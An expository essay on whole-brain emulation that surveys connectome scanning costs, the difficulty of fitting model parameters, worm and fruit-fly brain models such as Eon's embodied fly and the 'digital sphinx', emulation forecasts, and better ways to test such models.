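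Of the things a scan leaves out, the rules of learning may be the hardest to fill in. Synapses can change within minutes, and whole branches of a neuron can grow or disappear over days or weeks, but a scan captures one moment and destroys the tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues compare a connectome to a satellite picture of the Earth, when modellers would like a film. An emulation with the wrong rules might hold a sensible conversation and remember none of it the next day. That would also weaken the case for running it faster, because a mind that cannot learn gains little from extra subjective time.

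### Recording, labelling and fitting

The most direct way to find the missing values is to record a living brain's activity and then scan the same brain. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google have done this with a larval zebrafish. They recorded 70,000 neurons while the fish performed behavioural tasks, then imaged its brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

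Recordings capture a far smaller share of the neurons in larger brains. The best optical recordings follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, or roughly 1% of the neurons in its brain, at about 20 images a second. In one study of eight surgical patients, researchers recorded 596 neurons in total, at most about 100 at once, for 10 to 20 minutes at a time. Sampling all 86 billion neurons in a human brain 200 times a second would produce about 17 trillion measurements a second, nearly a million times the rate of the mouse recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain individually will never be feasible.

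Recordings also have a limitation that better equipment would not remove. If two neurons always fire together, a recording cannot show whether one drives the other or a third drives both. Experimenters can find out by activating one and watching the other. In animals they often do this with light, after genetically modifying the neurons to respond to it, but that method is not currently viable in people. The nearest human equivalent is to stimulate neurons in slices of living tissue that surgeons have removed from patients.

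Molecular labels might make it unnecessary to record the person's brain activity. Researchers would measure wiring, proteins and activity together in small animals, work out how the proteins predict each cell's behaviour, and apply the result to a dead human brain. This suits human brains better than recording does, because technicians can take as long as they need with dead tissue. Schons considers the approach speculative but surprisingly underexplored, and acknowledges that an accurate model might need hundreds of labels. The approach also assumes that findings from fish or mice hold for human neurons. Researchers could test this on slices from surgery, but only for the parts of the brain that surgeons remove.

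The other possibility is to have a computer adjust the unknown values until the model behaves correctly. Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) did this in *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, using about 67,000 model neurons to represent part of a mouse's visual cortex. They combined wiring data with laboratory measurements of neurons and synapses, then adjusted the model to match recordings of mice watching drifting stripes. The adjusted model also matched the behaviour of real cells at new contrasts and in natural scenes. This is a good sign, because a model that had only memorised the responses to stripes would probably have failed on natural scenes.

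### Why fitting is hard

A small group of neurons in the lobster produces a rhythm of three repeating bursts that moves part of its stomach. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) used it to test how tightly a circuit's output constrains the properties of its parts. Their simplified model had three neurons and seven synapses. They gave each neuron five or six possible versions and each synapse five or six possible strengths, from no effect to strong enough to overwhelm the receiving cell. They then simulated all 20,250,000 (5⁶ × 6⁴) possible circuits.

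About 20% of the circuits produced the bursts in the right order. The researchers then applied a much stricter test, which required each circuit to fall within an acceptable range on 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. They set the ranges using recordings from 99 lobsters, and 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, passed on all 15 features. These included every possible combination of the neuron versions, and six of the seven synapses still varied over their entire range of strengths. Even among circuits that differed from a chosen example by less than 10% on every feature, most synapses varied just as widely.

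An engineer could therefore match a recorded rhythm almost perfectly and still have nearly all the synaptic strengths wrong. Circuits with identical synapses also produced very different rhythms when their neurons had different internal properties, so even a wiring map that included every synapse's strength would not have been enough to predict the rhythm.

In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether real circuits vary so much between animals and whether a database of models can settle the matter. Their criticism concerns lobster biology and has less force against the lesson for fitting models, because even if every lobster had exactly the same settings, we could not identify them from the rhythm alone.

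If an emulation's behaviour is right, its settings matter only when conditions change. According to *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026), neurons with very different internal settings can behave alike in isolation and then respond differently to the same disturbance. An emulation fitted to recordings of a calm person might therefore react to fear or caffeine in ways the person never would.

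Prinz and colleagues suggest that requiring a model to behave correctly under many neuromodulators, not just in one condition, may partly solve this problem because fewer settings will pass. In a later study of 100 such circuits, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, the circuits tolerated errors in their synapses better than errors in their membrane channels. This is inconvenient for emulation because researchers can learn more from a scan about synapses than about channels.

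### How much the wiring settles

Results from flies are more encouraging. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the circuits that detect motion in a fruit fly's field of view. Their model had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, which they took from electron microscopy. They assumed that all neurons of one type have the same properties, and that the strength of a connection between two types is proportional to its number of synapses. This left 734 unknown numbers, compared with well over a million without the wiring.

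They set these numbers by training the model to estimate movement in video clips, rather than by fitting it to recordings of neural activity. They repeated the training to get 50 versions with different settings, then compared the versions' predictions for individual cell types with the results of 26 earlier studies. Some of the fly's neurons respond most strongly when light gets brighter and others when it gets dimmer, and experimenters already knew the preference of 32 cell types. The median prediction across the versions was right for all 32, and the version that was best at estimating movement was right for 30. The models also correctly identified the two best-known families of motion-detecting cells.

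Some versions of the model did the task well without having the right mechanism. One of the motion-detecting cell types responds to upward movement in real flies. In some versions it did too, but in others it preferred downward movement or had no preference. The average task errors of these three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so performance alone hardly distinguished them. A single measurement from a real fly was enough to tell them apart, and the versions that matched the real fly on this cell type also matched it on two others that feed into it.

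Detailed cell typing was essential. When the researchers replaced the 64 types with three broad classes (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed), the predictions became about as poor as those of a model with random settings.

This success depended on knowing what the circuits do, and emulation is supposed to need very little of that knowledge. The researchers could choose a suitable task because earlier work had shown that these circuits detect motion. The choice mattered, since models with the correct wiring but random settings accurately predicted whether cells preferred brighter or dimmer light but poorly predicted their sensitivity to direction. For much of the human brain, nobody knows what the equivalent task would be. The study is good evidence that wiring narrows the possibilities, but weaker evidence that engineers could complete a working model without knowing what a circuit is for.

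Lappalainen and colleagues also used artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits to investigate when their method should work. They trained a second network on the same task as the first, giving it the first network's wiring but not its settings. When only 10% of the possible connections existed, the activity of matching neurons in the two networks had a median correlation of 0.85. With 80% of the connections present, it fell to 0.38. Brains are sparsely connected, which favours the method. Adding approximate information about the strength of each connection raised the correlation above 0.9 however dense the wiring was.

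Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, fitted a model to recorded activity instead of training it on a task. A "teacher" network stood in for a brain. A "student" network had the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons, and the researchers adjusted it to match the activity of a small sample of the teacher's neurons. They tried this on several networks, including two based on fly circuits, one for controlling movement and one for keeping track of direction. The student could then predict the activity of neurons outside the sample well above chance, but only if it had the teacher's wiring.

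The sample did not have to grow with the network. Its size depended on the dimensionality of the activity, which is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe it. If a human brain's activity has few enough dimensions, recordings from a tiny fraction of its neurons could be enough to model it, but nobody has shown that it does. The student was also the same kind of network as the teacher, so only the settings were unknown, whereas modellers of real brains don't have that advantage.

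Wrong settings can even reverse a conclusion about the wiring. In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Liu (2026) used a model of the mushroom body, where flies learn about smells, to compare the region's real output connections with a shuffled version. With the best settings for each, the model with the real wiring retained what it had learned more accurately, by 9 percentage points. When Liu allowed only settings consistent with measurements from flies, the shuffled version was more accurate by the same margin. The result depended mainly on the proportion of active cells that belonged to one subtype. At about 44%, the proportion that imaging studies imply, the model with the real wiring could not learn the task at all. Real flies can learn about smells, so the model must lack something important. Other conclusions survived all of Liu's tests, including that the fly's internal compass needs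 its actual wiring to hold a direction.

*A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) applies one simple set of equations, with nothing fitted, to the complete wiring of a fly larva's brain and to random wirings with matching numbers and strengths of connections. The overall size and complexity of the response were much the same in both, but signals took different routes through the brain. An emulation could therefore show realistic overall activity even if its tracing was full of errors, and a test of overall activity alone might miss them.

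### The size of a human scan

Almost all of these results come from brains or circuits far smaller than a human brain. The table compares a mouse brain with a human brain, using figures from Schons and from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Approximate brain volume | 500 cubic millimetres | 1.2 million cubic millimetres |
| Largest sample at synaptic detail | About 1 cubic millimetre, with 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses | About 1 cubic millimetre, with 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses |
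| Sample as a share of the brain | 0.2% | 0.00007% |
| Fully proofread neurons in the sample | About 1,700 | 104 at first release |
| Images of a whole brain at 10 nanometres | About 1 exabyte | 2 to 2.8 zettabytes |
| Cost per neuron that would allow a map for about $1 billion | $10 | $0.01 |

Zanichelli and colleagues give the human sample's share of a whole brain as 0.00007% in their text but 0.000001% in a table. The figure in the text is roughly right, since the sample measured 1.05 cubic millimetres, about 0.00008% of the volume of a large human brain.

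The cost of tracing has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome, in 1986, to about $100 per neuron in recent projects on small animals. At $100 per neuron, a human connectome would still cost $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are more expensive, and Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project might take 17 years. Schons now thinks that combining expansion microscopy, protein markers and PATHFINDER could do it in about five years for $100 million. Nobody has yet combined these methods at that scale, but most of the projected saving comes from proofreading,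 where the improvement is best documented.

Even if proofreading became cheaper, the physical work of imaging the brain would remain. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of the fastest electron microscopes, each with 91 beams, would need about four years to image a mouse brain. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so imaging one in the same time would take about 48,000 of these microscopes.

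Compression makes storage a less serious obstacle. Uncompressed images of one human brain would fill more than a tenth of the world's estimated storage capacity in 2025. But researchers have already compressed such images 128-fold without harming the tracing, which would bring the total down to about 16 to 22 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The largest commercial data centres can hold several exabytes each. However, there is some risk in discarding the original images while nobody knows which details an emulation needs.

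### Forecasts

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimates when emulation might arrive by assuming that it needs four things: enough computing power, a project that can afford it, a method of scanning a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a model. Since nobody knows how long these will take, the model draws plausible values at random, works out a date, and repeats this 100,000 times. Each date is that of the last requirement to arrive:

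T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience),

where T_hardware is the year in which the project's budget first buys enough computing power. The level of detail varies around that of detailed electrophysiology (level 5 on the roadmap's scale), and the computing budget varies between $1 million and $1 billion. Serious work on scanning begins at some point within 30 years and takes about ten more. The time for neuroscience varies much more widely.

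In the scenarios where emulation arrives at all, the median arrival date is 2064. It arrives by 2053 in a quarter of them, by 2080 in three quarters, and before 2040 in only 2.4%. In 20% of all scenarios, computers never become powerful enough. When Sandberg used a different set of historical data on computing, the median moved only to 2059, but the share of scenarios without enough computing power rose from 20% to 51%. Sandberg says the model mostly combines his own guesses. It also sets no limit on the cost of scanning, which now looks like a serious omission.

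The last requirement to be met affects how fast the first emulations could run. Computing power came last in 56% of Sandberg's scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. If computing comes last, the first emulation will run at about real time or slower. If neuroscience comes last, computers may already be far more powerful than one emulation needs, and very fast emulations could follow almost immediately. Schons now regards biological data, not computing, as the main obstacle, which makes the second outcome more likely than in Sandberg's model.

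Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young fish's, between about 2029 and 2034. If that succeeds, a mouse could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Costs could be ten times higher, and the dates could slip by ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human. The human figure also seems to rely on falling prices, since Schons estimates in the same essay that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion with today's equipment. Schons doubts that AI will shorten the schedule much, because a lot of the work involves handling tissue, which can go only as fast as the chemistry allows. The emulations would be generic brains built from the data of many individuals.

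Neuroscientists in general expect a longer wait. Gizmodo's *This survey asked neuroscientists if memories can be extracted from the dead* describes a study by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, who surveyed 312 neuroscientists, including some memory specialists. Futurism gives their estimates as 2045 for a roundworm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. It presents these as dates for recovering memories from the dead, but the survey asked about whole-brain emulation. The human estimate is more than 70 years later than Schons's. Schons has probably studied the technology more closely than most of the respondents, but has also chosen to work on emulation, so neither forecast deserves much confidence.

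The survey also asked how likely it is that anyone could recover long-term memories from a well-preserved brain. The median answer was about 40%, but *How likely is brain preservation to work* shows that few answers were close to that. They clustered around 10% and 75%. Most respondents thought long-term memories lie mainly in the pattern and strength of connections, but they disagreed on which physical features a scan would have to capture. Those who were optimistic about recovering memories also tended to think researchers could build an emulation from a preserved brain without having recorded its activity in life.

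## What models of worm and fly brains have achieved

Small animals are the most direct test of whether knowing a brain's components is enough to copy it, because researchers have already mapped the complete wiring of some of them. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and an adult fruit fly has about 140,000 in its brain. If engineers can emulate a brain without a theory of how it works, they should be able to do so for these animals long before they can for people. So far they have had more success with the fly than with the worm, even though the fly has far more neurons.

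### Why a map of 302 neurons was not enough

Researchers published the worm's wiring in 1986, and Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten complete maps since then, from both sexes and five stages of development. Yet for decades nobody could turn these maps into a working emulation, because a wiring map leaves out information that an emulation needs. Computing power was not the obstacle, since an ordinary laptop can update simple models of all 302 neurons.

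Anatomy can be misleading even about whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron. The worm neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with the chemical glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases a peptide (a small protein-like molecule). Most worm neurons also have voltages that rise and fall smoothly instead of spiking, so the usual models, in which a neuron fires once its voltage crosses a threshold, fit them badly. It has been hard to measure what the wiring maps left out, because even today's best recordings capture only about half of the worm's neurons at once.

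The OpenWorm project tried to build a whole worm in software. *OpenWorm* (2018) describes how the project joined a model of the worm's body, which moves through fluid or gel, to a toolkit for building its nervous system. The developers hoped biologists would try out experiments on the combined model, such as deleting a set of connections between neurons. But the toolkit still needed realistic values for the connections.

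Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured the effects of the connections directly. They engineered worms whose neurons can be activated by a pulse of light and glow when active, then activated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the others. Across 113 worms, they got results for 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the worm's head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. Many other pairs responded too inconsistently to classify, and a large fraction of the pairs that share a direct connection reliably showed no response.

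The researchers compared these measurements with a model that sends signals along every path in the wiring map. The model based the strength of each connection on the number of synapses and its sign on the genes that the neurons express. Pairs of neurons with stronger predicted responses did tend to respond more. But across all pairs the agreement score, which would be 1 for perfect predictions, was below 0, which means that predicting the same average response for every pair would have been more accurate. The researchers then fitted the strength and sign of every existing connection to the measurements. The agreement improved but was still poor, so wrong strengths and signs were probably not the whole problem.

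Part of the explanation is that worm neurons also communicate by releasing peptides and other chemicals that drift to cells elsewhere. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that largely lack this kind of signalling. These worms had fewer effective connections, and the wiring map predicted them somewhat better. A neuron called RID, which has only a few weak outgoing connections, strongly affected three types of neuron that, according to the map, it should not. In the mutants, those effects shrank or disappeared. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through these chemicals, some of them in less than a second.

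This is a problem for emulating a brain from its wiring alone, but peptides and their receptors are components too. Most of the 53 pairs have a peptide in one neuron and a matching receptor in the other, so a scan with the right molecular labels might have revealed that they could communicate. The worm may also be an extreme case, because a peptide can cross its tiny head quickly, while diffusion in a larger brain might be too slow or too weak to have the same effect. The measurements are also limited because the worms were immobile during the recordings, and the engineered strain normally crawls at less than a fifth of the usual speed.

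### Worm models with bodies

In December 2024 Lei Ma's team at Peking University published BAAIWorm, a model of the worm *C. elegans*. The university's National Biomedical Imaging Center announced it in *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*. BAAIWorm connects a detailed model of the worm's neurons to a lifelike body in a three-dimensional environment. The neurons respond to what the body senses and control how it moves. The model worm zigzags towards an attractive target much as a real one does.

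The model has 136 neurons, chosen for their roles in sensing and movement, according to the team's description of its method, reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions*. The team gave the neurons realistic shapes and ion channels and connected them according to the wiring map. This was not enough to make the network's activity realistic, so the team had a computer adjust the strength of the connections, and whether each one excites or inhibits, until the activity looked right. Since many different settings can produce the same activity, the adjusted values may not be the worm's own.

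*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models a core group of neurons that control forward and backward crawling. It activates them one at a time in the model and compares the responses with those that Randi and colleagues measured. This is a better test than watching a model worm crawl, though the model covers only a small part of the nervous system. Without stimulation, the model settles into a state that favours forward movement, a bias that other researchers have also found in the worm's network.

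### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a much simpler model of a much larger brain. It has 127,400 neurons, all of them identical integrate-and-fire units. Each neuron i has a voltage v_i and a current level of input g_i, which follow two equations:

dv_i/dt = (g_i − (v_i − V_rest)) / T,  dg_i/dt = −g_i / τ.

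The voltage moves towards a level set by the input, while the input itself fades. The time constants are 20 milliseconds for T and 5 milliseconds for τ. When the voltage rises from its resting value of −52 millivolts to −45, the neuron fires and resets. If neuron j fires, the input to neuron i jumps by

w_ji = ± (number of synapses from j to i) × W_syn.

The sign is positive if j excites other neurons and negative if it inhibits them. Software predicts which it does from the appearance of its synapses. W_syn, the effect of one synapse, is the only number the researchers had to adjust. They set it to 0.275 millivolts, which made a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate when sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses must act at the same instant to make a resting neuron fire.

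MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the tube through which a fly eats. The researchers had used MN9's response to sugar to set W_syn, so that response was not an independent prediction. But the response did depend on the wiring. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 attempts, compared with every attempt using the real strengths.

The researchers then tested which other neurons could make a fly extend its proboscis. They activated 106 types of neuron in the model and, using light, in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would activate MN9, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of those did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. However, only 14 types had any effect, so predicting "no effect" every time would have been right for 87% of them. The model's success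 in finding 10 of those 14, with only one false alarm, is more informative.

The model also made new predictions. Taste neurons known as Ir94e respond to low levels of salt, and earlier work suggested that their activity attracts flies. The model predicted, and experiments confirmed, that these neurons suppress feeding on weak sugar but not on strong sugar. The model also predicted that sugar and water share much of the same pathway. When the researchers silenced the sugar-sensing neurons in real flies, fewer flies extended their proboscis to plain water.

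The grooming circuit was a more independent test, because the researchers had not used it to set W_syn. Touch-sensitive neurons in a fly's antennae trigger the fly to clean its antennae with its front legs. Two groups of these neurons connect directly to the same cell in the grooming circuit, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. Recordings from flies matched the model's prediction that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, which one might not expect from the synapse counts alone. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's effect, but nobody has tested this explanation in a fly.

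In total, the researchers could check 164 predictions, and 91% were correct. Without the screen of 106 neuron types, the figure was 84%. Changing W_syn by 30% in either direction lowered overall accuracy only to 85–88%. The assumption that glutamate always inhibits mattered more. When the researchers reversed it, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the screen's false alarm rate rose from 1% to 16%.

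These results support the idea that engineers can copy some of what a brain does without understanding it. The researchers had to know which neurons sense sugar and which one lifts the proboscis, but they did not need a theory of the steps in between. However, the fly predictions were easier to get right than the worm predictions. Randi and colleagues tested the size of the response in every pair of neurons they could measure, whereas most of the fly predictions were yes-or-no answers about two well-studied reflexes. Shiu and colleagues do not expect the fly model's exact firing rates to be accurate.

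The model's omissions explain some of its mistakes. Every neuron in the model is silent until something activates it, so inhibiting an inactive neuron has no effect. That is probably why the model failed on a cell type called Phantom, which seems to trigger feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also failed on a type called Usnea, which appears to signal with peptides. The model has no peptides, electrical junctions between cells, or internal states such as hunger. Its synapse strengths never change, so it cannot learn.

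### The embodied fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust from its antennae, walks on and eats. The company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* quotes the claim that the underlying brain model had predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That figure matches the score on the screen of 106 neuron types, which tested a single movement of the proboscis.

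Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and now heads engineering at Eon, worked with four colleagues to combine his brain model with Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the fly's visual system and an existing virtual body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory input from the body to the brain model, computes the model's response, and uses it to move the body.

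A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body. Eon's fly uses only a few of them. Two types steer the fly, another sets its walking speed, and others start grooming or feeding. The team set by hand how strongly each one affects the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then work out how to move the legs. Eon Systems compares this to predicting a car's movement from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without modelling the engine. The visual system also runs, but the company calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

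The brain model therefore helps determine when the fly walks, turns, grooms or eats, but not how its legs move. The triggers for grooming and eating are better tested, because they rely on circuits that the 2024 study had already checked against real flies. The walking is the most striking part of the video but provides the least evidence about the brain. Eon Systems warns against treating the fly as proof that wiring alone can produce an animal's full range of behaviour.

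Critics asked whether the wiring mattered at all. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga suggests that any random network might have made the virtual body walk if connected to it in the same way. Eon had not published enough detail for outsiders to test this. The article says that Eon connected the parts using deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, while the company says it chose the connections between brain and body by hand. Shiu largely accepted the criticism of the word "upload". He told the magazine that the result "is not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he would rather call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

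### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a University of Washington team showed that lifelike walking proves little. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body. Worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than the worm has neurons in total.

The worm model had all 302 neurons, with the strengths of their connections based on synapse counts. The fly's body had 148 sensors that measured the positions and movements of its parts, and 42 actuators that moved its six legs. The researchers mixed the sensor signals at random and fed them into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of what those neurons normally detect. An artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. The researchers left the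 worm model untrained and used deep reinforcement learning to train this network to copy the leg movements of real flies.

The resulting creature walked very realistically, with the right joint angles and leg coordination. Its neurons were also active in regular cycles, because its steps kept sending rhythmic signals back to them. But as Brunton and colleagues say, we learn nothing from the result about how either animal works.

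They attribute all the learning to the network between the worm and the legs. In their view, the worm's nervous system only had to turn incoming signals into activity varied enough for this network to use. They argue that a random network in place of the worm's nervous system would have worked equally well. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and a reviewer for the journal *eLife* asked them to repeat the experiment with random and shuffled wiring. Other reviewers pointed out that worms crawl rhythmically, so their wiring may be good at producing the kind of rhythms walking needs. It might be much worse at tasks like navigating by sight.

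These are fair objections to the explanation, but they do not rescue walking as a test. The weight of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it is if the claim is true than if it is false:

P(lifelike walking | the model emulates a fly's brain) / P(lifelike walking | it does not).

If training can make almost any network walk, both probabilities are close to 1, and so is their ratio, so seeing the fly walk should barely change anyone's opinion. The same is true of any behaviour a model has been trained to produce, but not of the feeding predictions of Shiu and colleagues, because nobody had trained their model to get them right.

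### The male fly map and its games

Eon's fly needed separate walking controllers partly because its brain model stopped at the neck. In September 2026, Google and HHMI Janelia, a research institute in Virginia, published a map in *Cell* that also includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. According to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, it covers the complete brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly, about 166,700 neurons, and is the largest brain map so far. A model based on it can in principle carry signals all the way from the eyes to the neurons that move the legs. Including the nerve cord matters because a separate map of the fly's nervous system, published in *Nature* in June, suggests that much of the control of behaviour is local. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*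 describes distributed circuits that work together without a central controller.

Within days, programmers were using the male fly's wiring to play video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes Jessica Paquette's version of *Super Mario 64*, in which Mario jumps around and repeatedly bumps into walls. Alex Wormuth connected the model to *Doom*. Each frame stimulates sensory neurons, and the resulting activity operates the controls. When the player takes damage, two dopamine-releasing cells receive a pulse, which HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* presents as punishment for mistakes.

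A real fly can learn from dopamine because dopamine changes the strength of its synapses. The *Doom* program uses the neuron settings of Shiu and colleagues, whose model treats dopamine cells as ordinary excitatory neurons and keeps the strength of every synapse fixed. Unless Wormuth added a learning rule, the pulses could make other neurons fire but could not teach the model anything. Another programmer had the male fly's wiring play *Pong*, and it did not improve. Downes (2026), in *I Made a Real Fly Brain Play Pong. It Didn’t Learn*, suggests that fly brains may be unable to learn *Pong*, in which case the failure is weak evidence about the model.

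The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined these programs in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that most of those whose code he could find do not show a complete path from sensing to movement. The creator of the virtual fly that played *Beat Saber*, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music, said that it had trained too heavily on one song and could not play others. It made little use of what it saw, so it had mostly memorised a sequence. Other projects put a flexible, trainable program on top of the wiring, or let training change the strengths of the connections themselves. Mineault says the connectome is irrelevant in those cases. He adds that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains are not conscious.

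A more careful hobby project, described in boat.horse's *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), uses a webcam as the fly's eyes and a small walking machine as its body. Sensors on the machine send signals about its movements to the neurons that give a fly its sense of balance and leg position. The *Doom* and *Mario* programs lack this feedback. The neural model is untrained, so the wiring does affect where the machine goes. But the neurons only set the speeds of the left and right motors, and the machine's mechanical design produces the stepping motion.

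### Better tests

A good test is one that a model with the wrong internal processes would probably fail. One such test is to predict neural activity that the builders did not use to set up the model. Zanichelli and colleagues welcome the first standard benchmarks of this kind, in which a model is given past recordings and a connectome and must predict the activity that comes next. This is harder than walking to reproduce with the wrong internal processes, but a model can pass without being an emulation. For example, Randi and colleagues best predicted which neurons would be active together in an undisturbed worm by using their own measurements of how neurons affect one another. Those measurements combine the effects of every path between two neurons, so they predict the outcome without reproducing the steps that lead to it.

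Interventions are more revealing, because if a model has the right parts in the right relationships, silencing a neuron in the model should have the same effect as silencing it in the animal. This test can't be run on the digital sphinx, because none of its 302 worm neurons corresponds to a neuron in a fly. Shiu and colleagues ran it with flies that were drinking water. They silenced six types of neuron that their model predicted were necessary, and drinking responses fell for five of them. They also silenced five types that the model predicted were unnecessary, and the prediction was correct for four.

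Predicting the effect of several interventions at once would be even harder. The worm atlas records what happens when neurons are activated one at a time, and Randi and colleagues say that future experiments should activate several together. A model could not predict those results by copying from the atlas. Builders could also use the mutant worms as a test by fitting a model to normal worms, switching off its peptides, and seeing whether it then behaves like the mutants.

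New situations are useful for the same reason, as the test of the *Beat Saber* fly on a second song showed. A familiar stimulus can also be a new situation for a real animal, since a hungry fly and a full one respond differently to the same drop of sugar. A model without internal states will respond the same way in both cases. Zanichelli and colleagues put behaviour outside the range of the original data at the top of their scale for judging a model's outputs.

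The same scale rates learning by how long it lasts, from seconds to years. A fair test would use something flies are known to learn, such as associating a smell with a punishment, and check whether the model learns and forgets it as quickly as flies do. With realistic settings, Liu's model of the fly's smell-learning region would probably fail this test.

Builders should repeat every test of a brain model with the wiring shuffled, a point Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory made to The Transmitter about the digital sphinx. If a random connectome does just as well, the result is not evidence that the model has copied anything from the animal.

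### How close the models are to emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues describe four steps for each of seven features of a model, from pure simulation (1) to the minimum they would accept as an emulation (4). The table applies their descriptions to the fly model.

| Feature | What step 4 requires | Fly model of Shiu and colleagues | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | A complete connectome with verified synapses | Almost complete for the brain, but without electrical junctions | Nearly 4 |
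| Share of neurons | Roughly the whole body | Roughly the whole brain | 3 |
| Cell types | Diverse, possibly including non-neuronal cells | Excitatory and inhibitory only | 2 |
| Plasticity | Full, including connections that grow and disappear | None | 1 |
| Neuron model | Several compartments per neuron | One integrate-and-fire unit per neuron | 3 |
| Neuromodulation | Several systems that affect one another | None | 1 |
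| Time resolution | Microseconds or better | About the duration of a spike | 3 |

Eon's fly scores about the same because it uses the same brain model. Its visual system has 64 cell types, but they have little influence on its behaviour. Models based on the male fly map score higher on the share of neurons included, since they cover the nerve cord, but the hobby projects that reuse the 2024 equations do no better on the other features. BAAIWorm has almost the opposite strengths. Its neurons have several compartments, which is enough for step 4, but it includes only 45% of the worm's neurons, and the strengths and signs of its connections were set by computer. Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing models of several species and found none that did well on every feature.

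By these criteria, nobody has yet emulated even a worm. Shiu helped write the criteria, which his own model does not meet. They are still a judgement about which details matter. His model reaches only step 1 on two features, but most of its feeding and grooming predictions that could be checked were right. Much of the missing detail may be unnecessary for reflexes that last a second or so.

A model can get a lot right about a fly without including plasticity, but it would be risky to assume that a human emulation could also leave it out. Mineault points out that wiring is very similar from one fly to the next and largely determines what a fly's circuits do, whereas learning shapes much more of the mammalian cortex.

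## How fast an emulation could run

Computing power has hardly limited models of worm and fly brains. But a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, and at that scale even very simplified models have run much slower than real time. The speed-up factor s depends on how much arithmetic a computer can do each second and on how quickly its parts can exchange signals.

### Computing and memory

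In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing power a human emulation would need to run in real time at each level of detail. They multiplied the number of parts by the operations needed to update each one and by the number of updates per second. At level 5, for example, 10¹⁵ compartments, 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates per second give 10²² operations per second. They also estimated when $1 million would buy such a computer, using one fast and one slow price trend.

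| Level of detail | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second in real time | Year when $1 million would buy the processing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008–2023 |
| 4. Spiking neural network | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
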